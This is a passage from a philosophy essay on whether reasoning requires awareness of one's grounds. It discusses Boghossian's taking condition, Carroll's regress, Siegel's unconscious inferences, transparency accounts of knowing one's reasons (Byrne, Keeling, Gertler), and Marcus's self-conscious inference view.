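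Boghossian raises two objections to dispositional accounts of following a rule. The first is that a person's dispositions don't cover the infinitely many cases that a rule does. The second is that following the rule is supposed to explain why she has the disposition, which it can't do if following the rule is just having the disposition. A simpler objection is enough here. The depressive also has a reliable disposition, to think of suffering when he thinks of fun. If having a disposition is enough for taking, he satisfies the taking condition, and the example that motivated the condition no longer counts as a case of something other than reasoning. One could add that the step must seem right to the reasoner, as Shea does with his appeal to a feeling, but then taking is no longer just a disposition.

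### Taking as part of reasoning

Valaris thinks Carroll's argument is a problem only for people who regard reasoning as a causal process. On his view, anyone who reaches a conclusion by reasoning believes that it follows from her premises, by which he means that they are conclusive evidence for it. But he takes this belief to be part of her reasoning, not one of its causes.

Suppose a detective finds a bloody knife in the garden and works out that, given the knife, the butler must be the murderer. According to Valaris, the detective has then finished reasoning, and nothing further has to happen for him to believe that the butler did it. Valaris points out that it is hard to make sense of someone who says "The knife is there, and it follows that the butler did it, but I don't believe that he did it". By contrast, someone can sensibly say "This cake is delicious, but I don't want any", because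 thinking a cake delicious merely tends to cause a desire for it.

The detective had to work out what the knife showed, but a person can't always work out what follows from what by further reasoning, so Valaris gives a different account of simpler inferences. Mary believes that a snake is an asp viper and that if it is, it is venomous, and she concludes that it is venomous. Valaris argues that someone who reaches a conclusion by reasoning also believes that the premises are her reason for it, and that she believes this without observing herself or inferring it. He adds that she can't, while reasoning, think that something is her reason without believing that it supports her conclusion. So Mary must believe that her conclusion follows from her premises. This doesn't start a regress, because she didn't need that belief to reach the conclusion.

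This reply to Carroll is ingenious, but it is less useful for explaining how people are aware of their grounds, because it relies on the assumption that Mary knows, or at least truly believes, what her reason is. Valaris defends this assumption by appealing to the transparency method, on which Mary would find her reason by considering the snake. Whether that method can reveal reasons is a separate question.

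Valaris's view has other drawbacks. Mary's ordinary logical competence leads her to the conclusion, and the belief about support comes with it. So for simple inferences Valaris keeps the first part of the taking condition, that she takes her premises to support her conclusion, but gives up the second, that she draws the conclusion because of this. His view also makes it very difficult to recognize a conclusive reason without believing what it supports. He allows that someone may fail to put two facts together if she learned them on different days. But he says that a mother who accepts that the evidence of her son's guilt is conclusive, and can't bring herself to believe he is guilty, really does believe it and is also in some conflicting state. He would have to say something similar about Lehrer's lawyer, that he does believe his client innocent on the basis of the evidence. Lehrer would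 welcome that result, but Goldman would not.

Eric Marcus has yet another answer to Carroll, on which inferring is itself a self-conscious act of representing one's premises as supporting one's conclusion.

### Inference without awareness

All these proposals are attempts to defend the idea that a reasoner appreciates her reasons. Siegel thinks that people often infer without appreciating their reasons, and she gives two main examples.

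In "Kindness", you are queuing at the post office and listening to the clerk talk to another customer about postage and stamps. It strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her facial expressions, her tone of voice and how she handles the packages, among other things, but you could not say what gave you that impression.

In "Pepperoni", you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you suddenly want no more after one and conclude that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to the pepperoni's salty taste, its greasy look, the way it reminds you of someone you dislike who loves pepperoni, and the moral case against eating meat, which has begun to affect you. If these influences went away, you would stop believing that the pizza is yucky.

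Siegel argues that these cases are inferences because they have the hallmark of inference, which she calls epistemic dependence, meaning that how well grounded your conclusion is depends on what you are responding to. An enemy's liking for pepperoni is a poor reason to think it yucky, and the grease may be a better one. The clerk's careful handling of packages may be good evidence of kindness, or it may be only a habit. You can't discover by reflection what you are responding to, so inference does not require self-awareness.

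Siegel invented both cases and stipulated what the person is responding to, so they aren't evidence of how often such cases occur. A patient person in the queue might also be able to work out that they were responding to the clerk's tone of voice. But Siegel needs only to claim that such a case is possible and that we would still assess the judgment as well or poorly grounded, which seems right.

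Siegel thinks there are two ways to keep the taking condition while dropping the self-awareness condition, and that both lead to trouble. First, you might take it that something or other about the clerk shows that she is kind, as people do when they say "I can't quite put my finger on it". But this vague thought isn't why you conclude that she is kind. Her voice and expressions led you to that conclusion, and they also explain why you have the vague thought. Second, you might take those very features to show kindness, but in a way that you can't become aware of. This could at least explain why you reached the conclusion, but Siegel doubts that it adds anything to the fact that you responded to the features, and it still needs an answer to Carroll.

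The second half of this argument is less persuasive than the first. Boghossian introduced taking both to make reasoners self-aware and to explain why the depressive is not inferring, and an inaccessible taking might still explain the latter. Siegel therefore needs some other way to separate inference from association, and she offers contrasts instead of an analysis. If observing that it is growing dark makes you remember to buy light bulbs because you associate darkness with light, you are responding to the concept of darkness, and any thought involving that concept might have had the same effect. In an inference, you respond to the information that it is getting dark. Siegel also thinks that Boghossian has not told us enough about the depressive, who is inferring on many natural ways of filling in the story, perhaps from the thought that his having fun is an anomaly.

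Siegel's contrast suggests a test, though she does not put it this way. Suppose the depressive learned that he had not really been having fun. If he had inferred his thought about suffering, he would have lost a premise and so have reason to reconsider it, but he would have no such reason if the thought had merely come to him by association. This test seems to distinguish inference from association without appealing to whether he takes one thought to support the other. But Siegel doubts that anyone can explain responding to evidence in other psychological terms, so someone who found taking mysterious may find responding mysterious too.

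Others also want to abandon the condition. Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian, recommends dropping it and compares inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the condition may be coherent but argues that it can't plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge people ordinarily think they have.

### Are these really inferences?

A defender of awareness can reply that "Kindness" and "Pepperoni" are not inferences in the relevant sense. Boghossian discusses only conscious, voluntary reasoning, though it may be quick and easy, like Ruth's. If a conclusion simply comes to someone, he thinks that to be fully rational she must ask whether to endorse it, and that this requires reasoning she can follow from beginning to end. In his 2018 essay, he adds that the kind of inference epistemologists care about establishes a person's reason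 for a belief, allows the belief to be assessed as resting on good or bad reasons, and makes her responsible for how well she reasoned.

But people seem to be responsible for more than the reply allows.

Suppose that a man in a queue decides the clerk is untrustworthy because of her accent, without knowing that this is why. We would think he had judged her badly, and we would not accept his inability to explain his judgment as an excuse. Levy, in *Who is a Reasoner?*, makes the more general point that some leading theories of responsibility do not require a person to be conscious of the judgments for which she is responsible. Levy also complains that requiring reasoners to be aware that their premises support their conclusions separates cases that belong together. Infants of 14 months watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head, and they copied this when her hands had been free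 but not when they had been occupied. A natural explanation is that the infants reasoned that she would have used her hands if that had worked, although they probably could not have formulated every step.

This is partly a dispute about the word "inference", and both sides could agree that there is a broad kind of inference that includes a more self-aware kind. The more important question here is whether people have grounds that they can't identify. If the clerk's manner led you to judge that she is kind, and your judgment is well or poorly grounded because of it, then her manner seems to be your ground, whatever we call the process. Keeling would say that it is only a cause, because you are not in a position to learn of it. But the processing in your eardrums is also a cause, and unlike her tone of voice, it doesn't give you a better or worse reason to think that she is kind.

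### Plovers, crows and visual systems

On Hilary Kornblith's entirely first-order account, a creature reasons when its representations of the world interact on the basis of their content. It need not represent its own beliefs or how they support one another. His evidence comes from animals, and Boghossian quotes the main comparison. A frog will suck up a metal pellet rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, and it keeps doing so with later pellets. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest, but it stops doing this for a particular intruder if it learns from experience that the intruder is harmless. Kornblith concludes that the plover combines what it sees with stored information about the past, and that this is reasoning.

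Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content. This is a good objection to Kornblith's definition as it stands, but a weaker objection to the plover example, because the plover changes its behaviour when it gets evidence that an intruder is harmless, and the depressive doesn't respond to evidence in this way. Kornblith could require the interaction to be sensitive to evidence, which would bring him close to Siegel. It is harder to rule out that the plover has merely learned to associate that intruder with safety.

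Levy describes a more impressive case, a New Caledonian crow named Betty who had used a hooked wire to lift a small basket of food out of a tube. When she had only a straight wire, she tried to lift the basket with it and failed. She then used a crack in a plastic tray to bend the wire into a hook, and got the food. Levy does not insist that Betty was reasoning, but thinks it would be unwise to rule it out by defining reasoning as conscious and explicit. Boghossian doubts that animals have enough control over their thinking to count as reasoners.

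Laukaityte and Colombo, in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, propose an even broader account. They count a transition between representations as an inference if we can evaluate it as more or less rational, given the organism's goals and environment. Animals can make such transitions, and so can parts of the brain and perhaps some artificial systems. They place association and inference on a continuum, with conscious, linguistic reasoning at one end. They defend this broad use of "inference" partly on the ground that it has been productive in science since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as involving unconscious conclusions.

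This fits scientific usage, but unlike Siegel, they count speed and usefulness towards the rationality of an inference. A bird that takes every shadow for a hawk may benefit from doing so, but its evidence that there is a hawk is poor. Boghossian would add that nobody is responsible for her visual system making two equal lines look unequal, even if she is responsible for believing that they are once she knows about the illusion. So their examples don't show that a person can draw a conclusion without being able to know why, and Siegel's are better evidence for that.

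### Two separate conclusions

Even if inference does not require awareness of one's grounds, such awareness, when people have it, may still be a second-order belief.

Siegel's cases support the view that inferring does not require knowing one's grounds, if you can infer that the clerk at the post office is kind without being able to learn what moved you. Kornblith's plover would support it too, if the plover really reasons. But Ruth knows that her reason for thinking the streets are wet is that it rained, and the fact that other reasoners lack such knowledge does not explain what hers consists in. A monitoring theorist can accept everything Siegel says about "Kindness" and "Pepperoni". If there is a mechanism that records inferences, it may simply have failed to record these.

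Carroll's regress does not refute the monitoring model either, because a second-order record of Ruth's inference would not be one of its premises. She could make the inference without the record, which would only help her to answer her neighbour. The regress refutes the view that her premises must include a belief about support before she can infer anything.

The reasons for thinking that taking is not second-order don't establish the same about knowledge of one's grounds, because a reasoner can take the rain to support her conclusion without knowing whether it was her ground. In the horoscope case, Ruth takes the rain to support her conclusion just as firmly, but she is wrong about what led her to it. To show that Ruth's knowledge of her grounds is not a second-order belief, someone would have to explain how she can correctly give "because it rained" as her reason without having such a belief.

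## Can one find one's reasons by considering the facts?

If someone asks whether you think there is going to be a third world war, you will probably think about armies and alliances, not about yourself. Gareth Evans pointed out that you would consider the same things if asked simply whether there is going to be one. When you answer the first question this way, you are using the transparency method, which is to answer a question about your own mind by considering the part of the world that your belief is about. According to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025), accounts based on this method have become some of the more promising explanations of how people know their own minds.

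Valaris relied on the method when he claimed that Mary knows her reason for thinking that the snake is venomous. If the method works for reasons, Ruth can answer her neighbour by thinking about rain and streets, and she doesn't need a monitor or a record of her inferences. But Evans was writing about how people know what they believe, and it is harder to see how the method could show them why they believe it.

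### From the world to the mind

Evans did not explain how you get from a conclusion about the war to a conclusion about yourself. Alex Byrne, in his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle 2011), proposes that you infer one from the other. Ruth's inference would be:

- It rained last night.
- So I believe that it rained last night.

Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, discusses Byrne's version of this, which is the rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

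The premise is hopeless as evidence for the conclusion. Rain falls on many nights without Ruth having any belief about it. But she can't infer anything from a premise unless she believes the premise, so if she makes this inference at all, its conclusion is true. (She might lose the belief halfway through, but the inference is so short that Byrne ignores this.)

The conclusion is true even if the premise is false. Byrne takes an example from André Gallois, in which someone believes on a fortune-teller's word that he will meet a beautiful stranger. He has no good reason to believe this and it won't happen, but he can still know that he believes it. Many epistemologists would object that nobody gains knowledge by inference from a falsehood. Byrne replies that the usual examples may not be knowledge because their conclusions could easily have been false. Here the conclusion could not easily have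 been false, because anyone who reasons this way has the belief he ascribes to himself.

Byrne thinks this explains why people are more reliable about their own beliefs than about other people's, and why nobody else can use the same method to find out what they believe. If Ruth's neighbour inferred "Ruth believes that it rained" from "it rained", he would be wrong whenever it had rained without her knowing.

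Matthew Boyle objects that such an inference would be mad. Ruth can see as well as anyone that the weather is no evidence about her beliefs, so it is hard to understand how she could rationally draw the conclusion. Byrne answers worries of this kind by saying that he is describing what people already do, not recommending a new way to find out what one believes. He thinks we should assume that it gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise, though he admits that he has not proved that it does.

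This doesn't quite meet the objection, since Boyle can deny that people do this. In *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Neta uses Boghossian's taking condition to argue that they don't. To infer that she believes it rained, Ruth would have to take the rain to support that conclusion. She could rationally do so only if she thought that it could not have rained without her believing it. A step can also lead to a true belief every time without being an inference. Neta imagines a logician who is caused to prove a new theorem whenever she thinks that she sees something green. All the beliefs she reaches this way are true, but she does not infer the theorems from what she sees.

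Someone who rejects the taking condition, as Siegel does, need not be persuaded by this. But Byrne would lose something if he gave up the claim that the step is an inference, because Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism makes the same transition. His account differs from theirs in that Ruth needs only her ordinary ability to reason, and he concedes that this advantage is under threat if the step isn't reasoning. He also objects to any special mechanism on the grounds that nobody seems to be self-blind, though Nichols and Stich's patients may be exceptions.

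### From what one believes to why

Neta adapts Evans's observation to reasons. If someone asks why you think there will be a third world war, you consider what indicates that there will be one. This seems as natural as the original observation. The corresponding inference would go from "the rain indicates that the streets are wet" to "I believe that the streets are wet on the ground that it rained".

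Neta argues that no inference of this sort is reliable in the way Byrne's is. I might think that some evidence indicates there will be a war, but that other evidence cancels it out. Or I might think that nothing cancels it out, but that it is too weak to settle the matter, and so have no belief either way. If we require conclusive evidence, the inference no longer covers most beliefs, since people can usually say why they believe things for which they have no conclusive evidence.

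In these cases, a person accepts the premise without holding the belief, or without holding it on that evidence. We could deal with most of them by adding the premises that the streets are wet and that nothing cancels the evidence of the rain. But the Ruth who relied on her horoscope accepts all of this and still doesn't base her belief on the rain. Although she must believe that it rained to use "it rained" as a premise, she can judge that the rain is a good reason without basing her belief on it.

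So a transparency theorist needs some other explanation of how people get from good reasons to their own. Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, proposes that we learn why we believe something by asking what good reasons there are for believing it. Ruth would ask what good reasons there are for thinking the streets are wet, conclude that the rain is one, and say that it is her reason.

Keeling compares this with a proposal that she builds from some brief remarks of Boyle's. (Boyle himself holds instead that drawing a conclusion already puts one in a position to know why one drew it.) On the proposal Keeling builds, Ruth would reopen the question of whether the streets are wet, reason "it rained, so the streets are wet", and then give the rain as her reason. Keeling has three objections. First, people who reopened the question would sometimes change their minds, but we rarely hear "no,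 that's wrong" in reply to "why do you believe that?" Second, they might just confirm that the streets are wet, without thinking of any reason. Third, the procedure is needlessly roundabout, whereas people tend to replace a hard question with an easier one.

I find the second objection the most convincing, because someone who is asked why she believes something nearly always offers a reason or admits that she has none. The first is less secure, because Gertler cites work by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft in which people who thought about why they felt as they did about their partners often changed their attitudes. Still, if people look only for reasons in favour of a belief, as Keeling supposes, that would explain why they usually keep it.

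Keeling suggests that the reason that comes to mind most easily will usually be the one that moved the person. She may have thought about it consciously when she formed the belief. She probably based the belief on what she considered a strong reason, and strong reasons come to mind when one is trying to justify oneself. A consideration that is influencing someone's thinking is also presumably easier to bring to mind than one that is not. Keeling says that this is an empirical claim. It is plausible but needs evidence, and a vivid reason that had no influence on the belief would mislead the person.

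Keeling doesn't want her account to depend on reliability alone. She holds that to believe something for a reason, one must be prepared to treat that reason as a good one. So when Ruth decides that the rain is a good reason, she partly settles what her own reason is, and Keeling thinks Ruth is aware of this in the way people are aware of what they are doing. But Ruth settles it only partly, because her belief about the rain must also sustain her belief about the streets, and she can't make it do so by judging that rain is good evidence. Being aware of making that judgment doesn't show her whether the one belief sustains the other.

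### The manager and the publication list

Suppose a manager at a research institute interviews a candidate whose accent grates on him. He barely glances at the application, but leaves the interview convinced that the candidate isn't good enough, and turns him down. Later a colleague asks why he thought the candidate wasn't good enough. The manager asks himself what good reasons there were to think so, looks through the file, and finds that the candidate has published very little. He sincerely answers that the candidate's publication list is thin.

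The manager is right that the candidate's list is thin, and that this is a good reason to doubt someone applying for a research job. His only mistake is to move from "this is a good reason" to "this was my reason". He has reached a false conclusion about his own mind from a true premise, whereas someone using Byrne's inference can reach a true one even when the premise is false.

Studying the file more carefully would not help. If the manager spent an hour on it, he might also find a lukewarm reference and become more confident of the wrong answer. He won't come across the accent this way, because he doesn't think an accent is a good reason to reject a researcher. To discover its influence, he would have to think about himself. He might recall that he hired someone with a shorter list last spring, or that he stopped listening after the candidate's first sentence, but his colleague could use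 the same evidence.

People generally try to believe things for good reasons, so their good reasons and their grounds often coincide. When the two differ, considering the facts gives them no basis for identifying their grounds.

Keeling can accept that the manager is wrong. In a similar example of hers, Alicia says she finds a new colleague, Bernice, unpleasant because Bernice did not smile at her in the corridor. Bernice is black, and Alicia habitually overlooks black candidates for jobs. Keeling says Alicia is mistaken about her reason, and an obvious explanation for the mistake is that she does not want to be racist.

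Keeling also has a more ambitious reply. She counts a bias as a mere cause, so she can say that the accent was never the manager's ground and that he therefore didn't overlook one. His mistake was to think he had a ground, and she allows that people can lack a reason without noticing.

This protects her claim that people are in a position to know the reasons they have, but it doesn't help the manager much. He would ask himself the same question and find an answer that seemed equally good whether or not he had a ground, so he can't tell from the answer whether he is in the favourable case. If he took the accent as a sign that the candidate was not very bright, the accent seems to have been a ground after all, like the clerk's manner in Siegel's example.

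Keeling describes someone who believes that Bowie, a cat, dislikes her, and whose reason is that he left her lap. Perhaps she takes this as a sign of dislike only because she is generally suspicious, but Bowie's leaving is still her reason. Similarly, the manager might have read the publication list before the interview and judged it harshly because of the accent. If he would have accepted the same candidate with a longer list, his answer is true, though it leaves out the accent's influence, which his colleague would want to know about.

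Keeling also says that her method reveals a person's present reasons for a belief, not her original ones. Perhaps the manager's low opinion is now based on the list, though it wasn't before he found it. We could test this by telling him that a page of the list had gone missing and that the candidate has published a great deal. If he reconsidered, the list would have become one of his reasons, but not if he went back to the file to look for another reason to reject the candidate. Even if the list had become one of his reasons, he would not have told his colleague why he originally rejected the candidate.

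None of this shows that the method is generally unreliable. Keeling argues that people usually have reasons for their attitudes and sometimes notice when they don't. In another of her examples, Diane says sheepishly that she probably dislikes a new colleague only because she hasn't slept. But Diane is now explaining her reaction by what she knows about herself, much as a friend might, and is no longer asking what good reasons there are.

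### Does the question create the answer?

The manager may have acquired a new reason by looking for one. Gertler raises this problem for beliefs. Suppose someone asks whether you believe it is raining, and you have no view. If you look out of the window, see rain, and say you believe it is raining, your answer is true, but you did not believe it when you were asked. Gertler compares this with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. You will be right every time, but you won't learn whether they were wiggling before you tried.

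One can avoid this by using only the information one already has, and Byrne makes clear that he is not asking people to open a new investigation. He knows that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii by recalling that Obama was born there, not by weighing the evidence again. Gertler replies that a person who restricts herself to stored information is no longer simply looking outward. Gertler compares this person to a diner whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. The diner is interested in the person behind her, but if she turns round to look, she can no longer answer the question.

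Even recall can mislead. In another of Gertler's examples, Nick knows that spilling salt is harmless, but whenever he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. If he considers the facts about salt, he will say that he doesn't believe spilling it brings bad luck. He would learn more by imagining the grains falling and noticing his dread. Gertler concludes that he still holds the superstitious belief, though one could say instead that he has only a habit and a feeling.

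The problem is worse for reasons than for beliefs. Someone who forms a belief in answer to a question at least has that belief by the time she answers, but someone who thinks of a new reason for a belief need not come to hold it for that reason. Her answer may therefore be wrong about her present reasons as well as her past ones. The manager's answer is wrong about both if he would keep his low opinion whatever the list contained.

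People also often remember what they concluded and forget why. Gertler can recall that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark without remembering her original evidence. That is enough for her to know what she believes, but not to know what first convinced her. Keeling replies that she may now believe Copenhagen is the capital because she remembers having had evidence. This seems right for the dates and capitals people learn at school. It is less convincing for the manager, who might seem to remember a month later that he had good grounds for rejecting the candidate, when he had none.

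Thinking about reasons can even change the belief itself. In Gertler's example based on Wilson and Kraft's work, Lucy has long believed she will marry Schroeder. When asked about their future, she thinks of his poor financial prospects because money has been on her mind, and she says she doubts they will marry. Her reasons for expecting to marry him are harder to put into words. If she then gives up her old belief, her answer will become true, but she will have learned nothing about why she held that belief for so long.

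Ruth is less likely to be wrong about her reason. She heard the rain, which is the obvious reason to think that the streets are wet, and she has probably not thought of another. Mary's inference about the snake is equally simple, so Valaris may be right that Mary can find her reason by considering the facts. It doesn't follow that the manager can.

### Respectable mistakes

If people find their reasons by looking for good ones, they should tend to err by citing considerations they approve of. They should rarely mention an influence they think is irrelevant, however strong it was. A mechanism that recorded inferences would record them whether or not the person approved of the considerations involved.

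The same influence should also be easier to report when the person thinks it is legitimate. Suppose another manager is hiring a newsreader and believes that listeners care about accents. If an accent puts her off, she should say so readily, while the manager at the research institute, who is put off just as much, talks about publications.

Someone may have two equally good reasons for a conclusion but reach it from only one of them. If she finds her reasons by considering the facts, the reason she gives should depend on which one comes to mind. An experimenter could test this by reminding her of the other reason after she has reached the conclusion, and seeing whether she then gives it as her own. If she has a record of her inference, the reminder should make much less difference.

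It is less clear how her mistakes would compare with an observer's. Ruth's neighbour can also ask what would be a good reason for thinking that the streets are wet, and he too will think of the rain. If the method gives Ruth any advantage, it is that her actual reason is more vivid to her than to him. But Keeling thinks that people don't use this method on one another, and that they mistakenly credit themselves with reasons more readily than they credit other people. So the manager, on hearing that a rival institute had turned down the same candidate, might immediately suspect that it was because of the accent.

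## Is drawing a conclusion already a way of knowing why one draws it?

When Ruth's neighbour asks why she thinks the streets are wet, she can apparently just tell him, without needing a method for finding her reason. On the self-conscious inference view, she can do this because she was already aware of her reason in drawing the conclusion. It holds that this awareness doesn't require monitoring by a second state, and that she doesn't have to guess her reason by asking what would be a good one.

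### Believers and biographers

The view grew out of an objection to treating self-knowledge as a kind of discovery. Moran thinks a person normally settles what she believes about something by making up her mind about it. If she learns of a belief only as an observer would, she is alienated from it, because it does not express her own judgment on the matter.

Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, contrasts two men who both say "I think my brother is a loser". The first says it after considering how his brother ended up in prison, and he is giving his opinion of his brother. The second says it after someone points out how badly he has been treating his brother, and he is only reporting that he has this belief. It may not even seem true to him that his brother is a loser, and if it doesn't, he can't use that claim as a reason for anything.

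In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler imagines asking an expert on international affairs how she knows that she believes a world war is coming. She replies that she has just judged that one is coming, and that her judgments are good evidence of her beliefs. Boyle's reaction to such self-reports is to "demand to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer".

A person can also learn her own reasons as a biographer would, from evidence about what she has done. Suppose the manager's colleague shows him a list of everyone he has turned down, and he accepts that he must have rejected the candidate because of the accent. He now knows what moved him, but he doesn't think the accent shows anything about the candidate. By contrast, when Ruth says "because it rained", she is also telling her neighbour that she takes the rain to show that the streets are wet.

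So far this only describes the knowledge people seem to have of their reasons. A monitoring theorist could accept the description and say that Ruth's commitment is distinct from her knowledge of it, though the two normally occur together. Moran's followers need to explain how the commitment and the knowledge could be the same thing.

### Counting cigarettes

Boyle borrows his explanation from Jean-Paul Sartre. In Roessler's version of Sartre's example, you are fiddling with your cigarettes when someone asks why. You answer at once that you are counting them. Until then you may have been thinking only about the cigarettes, but it is natural to say that you were already aware of counting and have now put that awareness into words. Sartre called such awareness "non-positional", meaning that your counting was not an object of your thought.

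Boyle thinks that beliefs work the same way because, for a rational being, a belief is an answer to a question that she can understand and consider. When Ruth judges that the streets are wet, she treats the question of whether they are wet as closed. In doing so, she is implicitly aware of believing that they are wet. If she then reflects, she makes this awareness explicit but gains no new information. Boyle adds that Ruth needs the concept of belief only for the reflection.

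This would extend easily to reasons. If Ruth closes the question because of the rain, she would be implicitly aware of her reason too, and her neighbour's question would prompt her to state it.

### Believing one thing in believing another

Marcus has a more ambitious argument, which starts from three things that seem to happen when Ruth reasons:

1. She judges that it rained.
2. She judges that its having rained implies that the streets are wet.
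3. She infers that the streets are wet.

People can stop at the second step. Marcus imagines Bob, who is making a frittata for a neighbourhood supper that evening when his boss phones and orders him to fly to Duluth straight away. Furious, Bob spends another minute trying to fish a piece of eggshell out of the yolks before he realises there is no point in going on. During that minute he had all the information he needed but hadn't put it together.

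In an inference, a person's own grasp of what the premises show has to move her. Adding another judgment to the premises does not supply this, as Carroll's regress shows. Nor, Marcus thinks, does adding a causal mechanism. Suppose that once the Tortoise has written enough premises in his notebook, something in him switches and he finds himself believing the conclusion. He would not have inferred it, because the belief would be something that happened to him.

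Marcus concludes that we should not have looked for a further ingredient. The first two steps sometimes fail to produce the third, but that doesn't mean something must be added when they succeed. When they do, Ruth believes that the streets are wet *in* believing that it rained. Recognising that the conclusion follows and drawing it are then a single act, much as Valaris said of the detective and the butler.

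A person can fall short of the good case in two ways. She may not understand her premises well enough. Someone who doesn't know that arthritis is a disease of the joints may say she has arthritis but deny having any trouble with her joints. Or her beliefs may be fragmented, as Bob's were. A man who has been to Switzerland and knows it is landlocked may say, after a moment's thought, that he has never visited a landlocked country.

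Marcus thinks that if neither of these things is wrong, a person who won't give up her premises cannot avoid the conclusion. He calls this rational necessity. His example is a father who finds money missing from his wallet and realises that his son must be stealing again. The father would like to believe that burglars took it, but he can't take the idea seriously.

Marcus holds that this "can't" is stronger than a law of psychology. We can imagine different laws of nature under which water contracts rather than expands when it freezes, but we can't imagine someone who clear-headedly believes that it will rain, and that rain implies wet ground, yet is unsure whether the ground will be wet. If someone claimed to be in this state and rejected every attempt to reinterpret her words, we would have no idea what she thought about the ground. An author who believes everything in her book, but also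 believes that it must contain a mistake somewhere, may seem to be a counterexample. Marcus replies that she doesn't deny any particular claim. He thinks she could not hold all the claims in mind together, as true, and still reject them.

The father's "must" is familiar, but many ordinary conclusions come without it. Someone who sees wet streets may think only that it probably rained. We could put the "probably" into her conclusion and say she must believe that it probably rained, but then she might accept that rain is probable and still have no belief about whether it rained. Neta noticed this gap in Byrne's account.

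The case against causal mechanisms is also incomplete. Marcus finds it hard to see how a cause could work through a person's understanding without being a blind trigger. Boghossian's tennis player may be a counterexample, since her intention controls her strokes and she knows what she intends. And rational necessity may be trivial. If holding two beliefs together just means holding them in whatever way makes the conclusion unavoidable, the conclusion is unavoidable by definition. Marcus needs to explain what holds beliefs together without mentioning the conclusion.

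### One self behind the premises

Suppose Ruth knows that it rained all night, and her neighbour knows that the drain is blocked. Together they have good premises for concluding that the street is flooded, but neither has missed anything by not concluding it. Ruth would have missed something if she knew both facts and didn't draw the conclusion. Marcus thinks that anyone who understands implication knows this, because knowing that some premises imply a conclusion is knowing that any one person who believes all the premises ought to believe the conclusion.

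Marcus writes in *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind* that to infer is partly to see oneself as "the common subject of the relevant beliefs". So when Ruth draws a conclusion, she must understand herself to be the person who holds those beliefs. If she weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, she may be wrong about many things, but not about whose conclusion it is. By contrast, if she learned of one of her beliefs from a detective's report on her behaviour, the detective might have followed someone else.

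Marcus concludes that a thinker's premises are together in her mind when she can ascribe them all to herself in this way, just by considering what is true. His example is a man who has repressed his belief that his childhood was miserable. The man thinks that people with traumatic childhoods should have counselling, but it doesn't strike him that he should. He might work out from his own behaviour that he believes his childhood was miserable. Marcus thinks that wouldn't be enough to let him reason from the belief, because he would know of it only as Moran's alienated person knows of hers.

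Tyler Burge explains the unity of a mind in the opposite order. If Ruth decides that one of her own beliefs is unreasonable, she has an immediate reason to change it and is normally disposed to do so. She doesn't have to change anything in her own thinking if she decides that her neighbour's belief is unreasonable. On Marcus's reading of Burge, such dispositions make a set of beliefs the beliefs of one mind. The concept "I" comes later and marks which attitudes the dispositions apply to. Burge thinks many animals reason without that concept.

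Marcus objects that a demon could have given him blind dispositions that happened to match the rules of logic. He would then form all the right beliefs without understanding why one followed from another. Also, a disposition that depends on a brain can break down, so it could not make believing an obvious contradiction strictly impossible.

The demon is a good objection to the view that understanding an argument consists only in having such dispositions. It is less clear that it refutes Burge's claim about unity, since the demon's victim still seems to have one mind. Burge could also defend a weaker claim of impossibility. The most doubtful step in Marcus's own argument is from being the person who believes the premises to thinking of oneself as that person. Ruth has to believe both that it rained all night and that the drain is blocked before she can conclude anything about a flood. But,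 as Boyle points out, she may be asking only whether the street is flooded, and not also what *she* believes.

### Does it matter what caused the conclusion?

Philosophers usually give causal accounts of both inference and basing. On a causal account of inference, a person infers only if accepting one thing causes them to accept another in the right way. Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't "blind"*, calls these philosophers causalists and argues that they either leave out the self-consciousness of inference or fail to explain the cases that made a causal account attractive.

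On Jenkins's account, Ruth's inference is the event of her accepting that the streets are wet. It counts as an inference because, in accepting this, she knows that she is inferring it. Its causal history does not settle whether it is an inference. This explains why Boghossian's depressive is not inferring when he thinks of suffering, since he is not aware of concluding anything from his fun. Jenkins agrees that Ruth must believe that her conclusion follows, since otherwise her inference would make no sense to her. But Ruth need not have believed this beforehand, because the same event can be both her coming to believe that the streets are wet and her coming to believe that this follows from the rain.

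Jenkins's larger aim is to explain how people can be active in forming beliefs even though nobody can believe something at will. If coming to believe something can itself be the last step of reasoning, the reasoner is active to the end. A causal account can instead suggest that she only sets her thoughts going and waits for a belief to arrive, a picture Jenkins calls "mental ballistics". Jenkins presumes from the start that inference is self-conscious and defends this presumption by what it helps to explain, so the argument will be less persuasive to readers who are not worried about agency.

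Leaving causes out creates a problem, since a person's grounds are what actually moved them. Suppose the horoscope produced Ruth's belief, but she takes herself to be inferring it from the rain. Jenkins can reply that Ruth, in this case, only seems to know that she is inferring it from the rain. That is surely right, but it is hard to say what she has got wrong without mentioning what caused her belief.

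### One state or two?

Monitoring theorists and Marcus agree that Ruth is aware of her inference and knows something about her own beliefs, so they can both accept that the content of her knowledge is second-order. They disagree about whether this knowledge is something in addition to the inference.

On the monitoring model, Ruth infers that the streets are wet, and a further state represents her doing so. Without that further state, she would still have made the inference but could not report it. On the self-conscious inference view, without her awareness there would be no inference in the demanding sense, but at most one belief causing another. A reasoner who is blind to all her own reasons is therefore possible only on the monitoring model.

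The monitoring model and Marcus's view also differ about what explains what. On the monitoring model, a reasoner knows what she did because a monitor reliably tracks it. Marcus holds that what she did was an inference partly because she understood what she was doing, and that "I believe the streets are wet because it rained" expresses that understanding. Kriegel's is the monitoring theory closest to Marcus's view, but he still holds that one part of the conscious state represents another.

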